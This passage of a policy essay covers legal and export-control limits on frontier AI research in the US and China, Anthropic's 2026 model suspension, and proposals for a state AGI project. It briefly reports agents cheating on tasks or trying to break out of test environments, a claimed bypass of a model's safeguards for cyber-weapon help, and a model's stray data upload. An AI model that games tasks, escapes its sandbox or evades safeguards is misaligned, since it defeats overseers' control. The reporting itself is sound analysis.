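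Reviewers would also have to judge what a piece of research might lead to. The Google researchers who published the transformer were working mainly on translation, and a reviewer could easily have approved their paper as harmless. A reviewer who wanted to avoid such mistakes would have to block much ordinary computer science. Some safety research would probably be at risk too, since it often involves studying how to train capable models.

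Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. What a government may do to its own scientists also depends on domestic law. Scher and colleagues argue in the earlier paper that continuing the race is the greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled a superintelligent system might gain unrivalled power. That comparison is persuasive only to people who think such a system is likely to arrive soon. Even then, these powers would mostly burden universities and companies that inspectors can find, while a secret state programme could continue.

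## What the law lets a state restrict

A government needs national laws to enforce limits on AI research, whether it acts alone or under a treaty. The United States is the most important case because its companies build most of the frontier models. American law gives the government very little power over published ideas, more over model weights, and an uncertain amount over the use of hosted models.

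### Publications

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was improving its weapons with American science. In August 1982 the Defense Department stopped authors from presenting about 100 papers at an optics conference in San Diego. The next month a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson published *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel agreed that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but found that very little of it came from universities or open science. It recommended that the government classify the few results that needed protection and leave nearly everything else unrestricted.

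For a small grey area in between, the panel would have allowed lighter controls if a field met four conditions:

- It was moving quickly from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or was dual use and involved production methods.
- Its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States was the only source, or any friendly country that also had the knowledge protected it equally well.

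AI training methods would meet most of these conditions because they are dual use and reach products within months. But the United States is seldom the only source, because Chinese laboratories work on the same problems and publish many of their results. The exceptions are methods known only to American companies, which already keep them secret.

President Reagan adopted the panel's main recommendation in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive set the policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it; otherwise, it may not restrict the research unless a statute provides for it. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share,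 and contrasts it with companies' proprietary research.

NSDD-189 is still in force, but it protects little of today's frontier AI research because companies fund most of that work themselves. A president could also revoke the directive without Congress's approval.

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations contain a broader exemption. They do not apply to most unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on freely, or to research that scientists intend to publish. Universities depend on the research exemption because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Without the exemption, a professor might need a licence before explaining an experiment to a foreign student.

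An AI company loses this protection for any research it withholds. That makes little difference for now, since most AI methods are not on the control list and can go to most countries without a licence. But if Commerce added a method to the list, a company that had kept it secret might need licences to share it with some of its own engineers.

#### Secrecy without a government contract

Two older statutes let the government impose secrecy on people who have never worked for it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the patent office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order after he applied for a patent on a cipher device. The government lifted it within months, after protests. The act works only if somebody applies for a patent,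 so a company can avoid it by keeping its training method a trade secret.

The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, goes much further than ordinary classification, which does not cover a discovery that a company makes with its own money. Under the Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or making their explosive material is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

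Only one court has ruled directly on born secrets, in 1979. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge blocked it at the government's request. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter that revealed much of the same information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's decision.

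The US government faces a difficult standard when it tries to block publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts have since looked for proof that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

Free-speech protection also covers some software. When Daniel Bernstein challenged the encryption controls of the 1990s, a district court and then an appeal court accepted that cryptographers exchange ideas in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The appeal court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeal court held that the constitution protects source code, but that judges may also consider what the code does.

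### Could the government classify AI research?

In their September 2025 paper on these precedents, Mark and Scher compare two policies. The government could require a licence before a company releases a model, or it could classify research methods much as it classifies nuclear designs. They think courts would accept licensing much more readily.

Mark and Scher base their reasoning on how people use each part of a model. Engineers write training algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students, so the constitution probably protects them, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, which they believe the appeal court in Bernstein's case declined to protect. The judges actually expressed no opinion on object code, but the conclusion is still plausible, since courts have often allowed the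 government to restrict software because of what it does. One court, for example, let prosecutors pursue an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

A government could also base a licensing scheme on risks that have not yet materialised. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But if a licensing scheme restricts speech, courts expect it to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and they expect the government to bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

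Classifying a paper is harder because the government would have to prove direct and immediate harm. Mark and Scher noted that courts had not yet seen a demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the atomic bomb. The evidence of danger is stronger now, after Claude Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face. That evidence would be more useful for blocking a model than for blocking a paper, since a paper's readers would still have to train a model and find a harmful use for it. But the judge blocked the hydrogen bomb article even though its readers would have needed plutonium and a large industry.

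Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for AI, but the act covers a narrow subject in which the government was once almost the only employer. A better way to train neural networks could improve translation, medical imaging and weapons. If Congress made all such methods "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they are created, thousands of researchers could break the law through their ordinary work. If the law covered only methods for dangerous models, researchers would often have to guess what their results might lead to.

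Restrictions would also be awkward to enforce, since the government often avoids prosecuting leaks for fear that a public trial could reveal more secrets. It would also need a new statute before it could classify private AI research on any significant scale. Mark and Scher warn that an agency's normal procedures may be too slow for AI. A rival might find a method before officials had written a rule about it.

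### Weights

The Biden administration was the first to put model weights under export controls. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to any other country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department believed no existing model had reached that level. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025) lists 18 favoured destinations, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, for which Commerce would normally approve a licence. Commerce would normally refuse licences for most other destinations.

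The rule exempted published weights, however powerful the model. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest open-weight one. If the largest open-weight model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could have exported the weights of a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶. This was partly reasonable, because there is little point in withholding a model from a rival that can download a stronger one. But the rule used the number of training operations as a measure of strength, and a well-trained small model can outperform a badly trained large one.

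A company could also build a closed model on top of an open-weight one without coming under the rule, as long as the additional training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would soon have been out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed to train a model sixfold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. Jared Kaplan has stated that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the rule would have missed several frontier models. A lower threshold would have covered them, along with many older and weaker models.

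Even a well-chosen threshold would not have stopped thieves, who would have ignored the licensing requirement. In practice, the rule would mainly have limited where companies could keep copies of their models. That could still have been useful, because a copy in a poorly guarded foreign data centre is easier to steal.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. The control on weights formally stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when Commerce removed it in a new rule about chips and data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No standing American export control now singles out the weights of frontier models.

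### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict the model itself. Fable was a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with safeguards for public use. The department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to respond. American citizens and lawful permanent residents could keep their access, but Anthropic could not reliably identify them, so it shut both models down worldwide.

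Commerce had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Using one to cut off all foreigners worldwide was new. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through the interdepartmental review that licence applications receive (S&P Global, 2026).

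#### The dispute over the danger

The government believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get Fable to help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

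Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. It says the technique consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It also says that in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct.

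#### The legal grounds

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the ban, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in an analysis on Mondaq (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require licences for exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The intelligence risk was real, given what the models could reportedly do, but it hardly explains a ban that covered a Canadian law firm or a Japanese hospital.

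The larger question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control:

| Object of control | Legal basis | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Strongest, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign staff who work with them directly |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for such answers, if the company's filters work |
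| Any use of the hosted model | Doubtful, because remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export | All foreign users |

The June letter took the broadest approach, although Commerce itself had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that a user who receives an answer never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

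The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer because customers can distill it. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison probably understates the problem, given how heavily Alibaba and others have distilled Claude. But the risk comes from collecting answers in bulk, which is a reason to limit bulk collection and does not make every answer to a foreign customer an export.

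Congress also seems to have thought Commerce lacked this power. In January the House had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote use of controlled technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by late November. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

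Sanctions law was a possible alternative, since the Treasury already restricts the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of that law against "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. The June letter would also have been hard to defend as a licensing scheme under the free-speech cases, because it gave Anthropic no clear standard to meet.

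#### How it ended

On 26 June Commerce allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

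The order lasted 18 days and probably did little to slow China, because Anthropic's other models stayed online for anyone distilling them. It most hurt customers in friendly countries and security teams that had been using the models for defence. Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, a podcast with the export control expert Chris McGuire, includes the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips behind them reach China.

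Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *Mythos danger false alarm*, from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, says that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers, though it is too early to know how many will leave. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Washington did not set out to cut Europe off, and that the order covered all foreigners because export control was the only tool immediately available. That is a fair reading of the motive, but losing access does the same harm to a hospital whether or not Washington intended it.

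American critics objected mainly to the procedure. CFR's *Myths, fables and hard truths about AI governance* blames the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to stretch powers Congress granted for other purposes. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to create it through a transparent process based on technical facts.

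### A voluntary review and a rule on chips

The order to Anthropic came ten days after President Trump promised a lighter approach. His executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the review lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A classified test is used to determine which models qualify, and officials help choose the partners who get early access. The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

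Developers have good reason to take part anyway. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's process. OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and given the model first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers".

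Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release test results or say who had taken part. A foreign customer therefore cannot find out what a model must do to pass, or what might lead Washington to withdraw it.

Congress has not yet enacted a clearer system. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government stop a release (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A separate House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum safeguards and generally let states keep laws at least as strict (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Both parties support some compulsory rules for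 frontier developers. But Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Democrats will control Congress from January while a Republican still holds the White House.

Controls on hardware have moved faster. The November rule that removed the control on weights requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each.

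The rule can also cover chips that have already left the country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre with such chips needs permission if it later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company. Because Commerce attaches the condition to the chip, it doesn't have to decide whether remote access is an export. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have also agreed to put three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defence package.

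The Commerce Department could not easily write the same kind of rule for models, because a rival with a copy of the weights needs nothing further, whereas a chip buyer usually wants more chips from the same supplier.

### How publication defeats control

The export rules exempt published technology, so they restrict a model less once its developer has published the weights. A company that keeps its weights secret and checks its customers can still receive an order like the one in June. Under the exemption's wording, Anthropic could arguably have avoided the order by posting Fable's weights online, which would have given every foreign government access to what Commerce wanted to keep from them.

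Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exemption for published material even without publishing Fable's weights, because the model was already in wide use. That argument is difficult to reconcile with the company's better one, that customers never receive the model. If nobody outside the company has the weights, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published them.

Commerce wrote the exemption and could narrow it. The department already excludes some published encryption software and files for printing guns at home. A similar exception for the weights of very dangerous models might survive in court if judges agree that weights are not speech. Officials would have to apply it before a model's release, and it would restrain only developers within reach of American law. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through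 export controls, although it can regulate AI better at home. Their claim is too sweeping for chips, but it is right about any model that a foreign developer is free to publish.

The government would find it harder to restrict papers, because both the constitution and the export rules protect them. It persuaded a judge to block the hydrogen bomb article, but a letter published in another newspaper ended the case. This gives researchers who oppose secrecy a reason to publish early, and officials who want secrecy a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

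Officials can stop publication of a result only if they know about it beforehand. Under the voluntary review, they see a finished model shortly before its release. By then, the company may have been using the underlying method for months, and its staff may have taken it elsewhere. No American law requires a company to tell the government when it discovers a new training method.

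## China's openly released models

China's leading AI developers are mostly companies, and the state has much more power over them than the US government has over American ones. It licenses their products, controls what their models may tell users and can undo their deals. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts how Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and how a Chinese security review led to the reversal of the deal. Yet Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their flagship models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs private. This suggests that freedom from government control is not the main reason companies publish their research.

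Research can therefore stay open under a powerful state. The state can close it when it wants to, but until recently the Chinese government saw more to gain from leaving it open.

### Why the companies give models away

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese developers started by building on Meta's open Llama model and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. They were behind, and a company that is behind loses little by releasing its models openly, since few customers abroad will pay for a closed model when they can buy a better one. Baidu initially kept its models closed but later released the weights of some of its flagship models.

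Chinese companies also publish their models' weights because they lack compute. Three days after announcing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of capacity. In Krywko (2026), *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that publishing the weights lets a company short of compute reach users through every cloud provider that chooses to host its model. Chan thinks American chip controls make open release more attractive, though they don't fully explain it, and if he is right, the controls have helped to spread Chinese models even though they were meant to hold them back.

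Moonshot can still earn money from K3 after releasing it openly. It sells access to the model at about a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the licence requires large commercial users to pay (ChinaTechNews (2026), *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race*). Goldman Sachs expects that Chinese developers may also charge cloud platforms for hosting their models (Dina (2026), *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). These terms matter to companies that could be sued, but a foreign army can ignore them, as Chinese military researchers ignored Meta's licence terms.

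Openness has won Chinese models users abroad. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, puts Chinese models at 41 percent of downloads from the Hugging Face platform over a year. Downloads are a rough guide to use, because one company's servers may download the same model many times. ChinaTalk also credits openness with winning Chinese developers trust and brand recognition.

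A good reputation presumably helps with hiring too, for the reasons Bostrom gave. But the need to attract ordinary engineers may be declining. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* cites Chinese reporting that applicants to AI laboratories now struggle even to get an interview.

The Chinese state encouraged open release. Colville traces the official slogan "open-source and openness" to a 2017 government AI plan, which argued that engineers who shared code and tools would quickly build up the country's AI industry. The plan also called for a "two-way transfer" of technology between civilians and the military, so Beijing expected openness at home to help its military. Openness also benefits industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how cheap open models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, which then produce real-world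 data.

### What they keep back

Most Chinese open-weight releases leave out the training data, the methods for preparing it and the training code. DeepSeek has published more about its data than many developers have, but the information is hard to interpret. It acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denies intentionally adding such data, but only for the "cooldown" phase of pre-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek does not separate the pages it crawled itself from datasets that already existed.

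Safety testing is even harder to follow. SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases, or under 4 percent. Some of the others may have been tested without the results being published. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their tests. Many also have no whistleblower policy. Under Chinese rules from 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public.

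Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list and announced that future findings would go through state databases. Homeland Security News Wire suspects the government stepped in, which is plausible but unproven.

Technical papers are a partial exception to this secrecy. In several from 2026, Chinese laboratories describe agents that cheated on tasks or tried to break out of a test environment. Outsiders can't tell which incidents laboratory managers, or officials above them, left out. The United States and China have been working on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

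China thus releases its models fairly openly but discloses fairly little about what goes wrong with them. Foreign governments can partly make up for this by running their own tests for as long as they like once the weights are public.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of the software used to train it. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. It has a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computation by using only some of the parameters for each piece of text. Moonshot said that this and other improvements had raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent.

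The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and covers only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome, K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. CAISI had earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent, so differences of a few points mean little. Results for the last stage, in which the attacker runs code of its choosing on the target, are more informative. The strongest closed models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not reach it on any.

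The institutes also tested K3 on the simulated 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. The attack covers about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

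One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one such run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so a state could afford thousands of runs even at several times that price.

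The simulation was easier than a real attack, though, because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company would probably notice long before the twenty-second attempt, but an attacker could instead try 22 different companies once each.

In another respect, the assessment understates the danger of K3. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers do not get those versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between K3 and Claude with its safeguards on, Claude's practical advantage was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and K3 might even have been more useful.

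Other Chinese models soon passed K3. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. According to figures quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Defenders could therefore rely on the July assessment for only about a month.

### Where Beijing draws the line

Chinese officials already had doubts about open release when K3 appeared. Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models* reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Two weeks later, Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* story that the ministry had asked companies about letting foreigners download weights at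 all.

On 17 July, between the two reports, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and opposed "overstretching" national security, a complaint plainly meant for Washington. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* described a growing tension between this message and the curbs under discussion. The message and the curbs are compatible if Beijing means to share good models but hold back its best.

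The draft controls of 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of restricted exports, banning six outright and requiring a licence for the other 17. The bans cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and models trained on what China calls its "core data". The licensing list includes AI that finds software flaws, some chip designs, and the weights, source code and architecture of large models.

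A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three criteria: it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure of capability. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and that the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models, including K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

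The two tests give such different results because of the mixture-of-experts design. Training takes roughly six operations per token of text for each parameter in use. One of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but, going by its name, uses about 95 billion at a time. If we assume for illustration that Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁵, operations. The model would be far below the compute threshold and well above the size threshold. Developers can stay under the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but Alibaba wants to reach between 5 and 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

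How a company takes the model abroad matters as much as how strong the model is. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and the ministry's own explanation in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* suggest the following scheme for models on the licensing list:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
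|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model on servers abroad | Licence needed, probably automatic if the company built and runs the data centre |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign company | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Probably an automatic licence, on registration |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Exempt |

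The exemption for published work resembles the American one, but the Chinese state could intervene before publication. A company about to post new weights has not published them, so it would seem to need the automatic licence first. Officials could grant that licence routinely or use it to block the release. The promised automatic licence also covers only technologies on the licensing list, so a developer whose model might fall under the ban on malicious code has a strong reason to weaken the model's hacking ability before release.

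The catalogue was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The comment period had ended on 15 November. But a requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance took effect on the day of the announcement. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) treats licensing weights to a foreign user as such an export, and warns that companies cannot yet rely on the easier treatment promised for open source. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open releases.

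#### How companies responded

Developers have already changed what they release. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' offensive cyber capabilities. The proposed ban may not be the only cause. Alibaba was selling closed models before October, and a company that needs revenue has other reasons to withhold its best model's weights.

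Moonshot's K3.1 Pro shows that removing cyber material from training data may achieve little. With that material removed, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the cuts (The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The previous model had scored 33 percent. General improvements in coding brought back most of the hacking ability, and Moonshot still published the weights on 5 November.

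Moonshot's stated policy is to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This allows it to publish anything up to the level of the best closed model, so every advance by Anthropic or OpenAI raises the limit.

### Who gains from a rival's free models

American start-ups and security teams gain a lot from Chinese open models, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. A blog post by the American investment firm a16z estimates that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. That figure leaves out start-ups using closed models. American frontier developers lose out because they have to compete with models that are free to download.

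The American government also benefits from these releases, because it can examine the weights of Chinese models and test what they can do. Beijing, by contrast, has to study Claude through an API that Anthropic can shut off. Examining the weights is useful to a government inclined to assume the worst about its rival, though it reveals nothing about models that Chinese laboratories have not released.

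Free weights are even more valuable to countries with no frontier developer. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese models would most hurt firms that can't afford the big American laboratories' fees.

Woodward and Rogoyski say open weights are both a more capable and a more politically exposed hedge against losing access to American models than people commonly assume. Washington could press its allies to stop using Chinese models, and Beijing could stop releasing them. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies building on DeepSeek and Qwen now face that uncertainty.

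Some users also worry that Chinese models will send their data to China. The AI company Cohere found that a Qwen model running on a local machine tried to upload a short line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Security firms reproduced the behaviour and thought it was more likely an accident of training than a deliberate back door. Users can block outgoing connections, but many small companies won't think to do so.

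Attackers also benefit from openly released models. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Chinese hospitals and ministries run vulnerable software too, and the Ministry of Commerce cites the danger from non-state attackers as a reason for its draft controls.

As long as Chinese models trail American ones by some months, publishing them gives the United States little it doesn't already have. It gives much more to India, Japan and Taiwan, which have no comparable models of their own and whose armed forces China also has to plan for. The Chinese government has so far accepted this in exchange for customers and influence. If a Chinese company took the lead, releasing its weights would also give the United States capabilities it lacked, which would be a far greater strategic loss for China.

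## Whether to move frontier research into a closed state programme

A government that cannot control companies' research through the law could take over the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, by about 2030, and thought the US government would be leading the effort to build it by 2027 or 2028.

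In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea the first of its 32 recommendations. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as quoted by MeriTalk, and defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Despite the name, the programme would fund leading AI companies through long-term contracts, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. These contracts would speed up research, but they would close it only if the government required secrecy in them.

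### The case for a state project

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months might decide a war, because superintelligence could make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He thought companies could not protect such a lead, because they barely vet their staff and cannot withstand a foreign intelligence service. A government can investigate researchers, monitor them, make them work in secure rooms and defend data centres against physical attack.

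Theft would also undo a company's precautions. Delaying a training run for three months to check that it was safe would achieve little if a less careful state was already running a stolen copy.

He also thought that private companies should not control anything this powerful. Democracies don't let chief executives control nuclear weapons. Courts, elections and military tradition have long restrained governments, but he wrote that AI companies' own governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested".

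In the programme Aschenbrenner imagined, companies would still do much of the work. They would merge more or less voluntarily, under contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site. Civilian products would follow once the danger had passed, as Boeing's 707 airliner followed its bombers. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, and other countries would get a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

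The president might not need a new law to set up such a programme. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act may allow the government to make companies accept defence contracts and to control who gets essential supplies. If the government took most of the advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would still be privately owned.

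### How much a few months are worth

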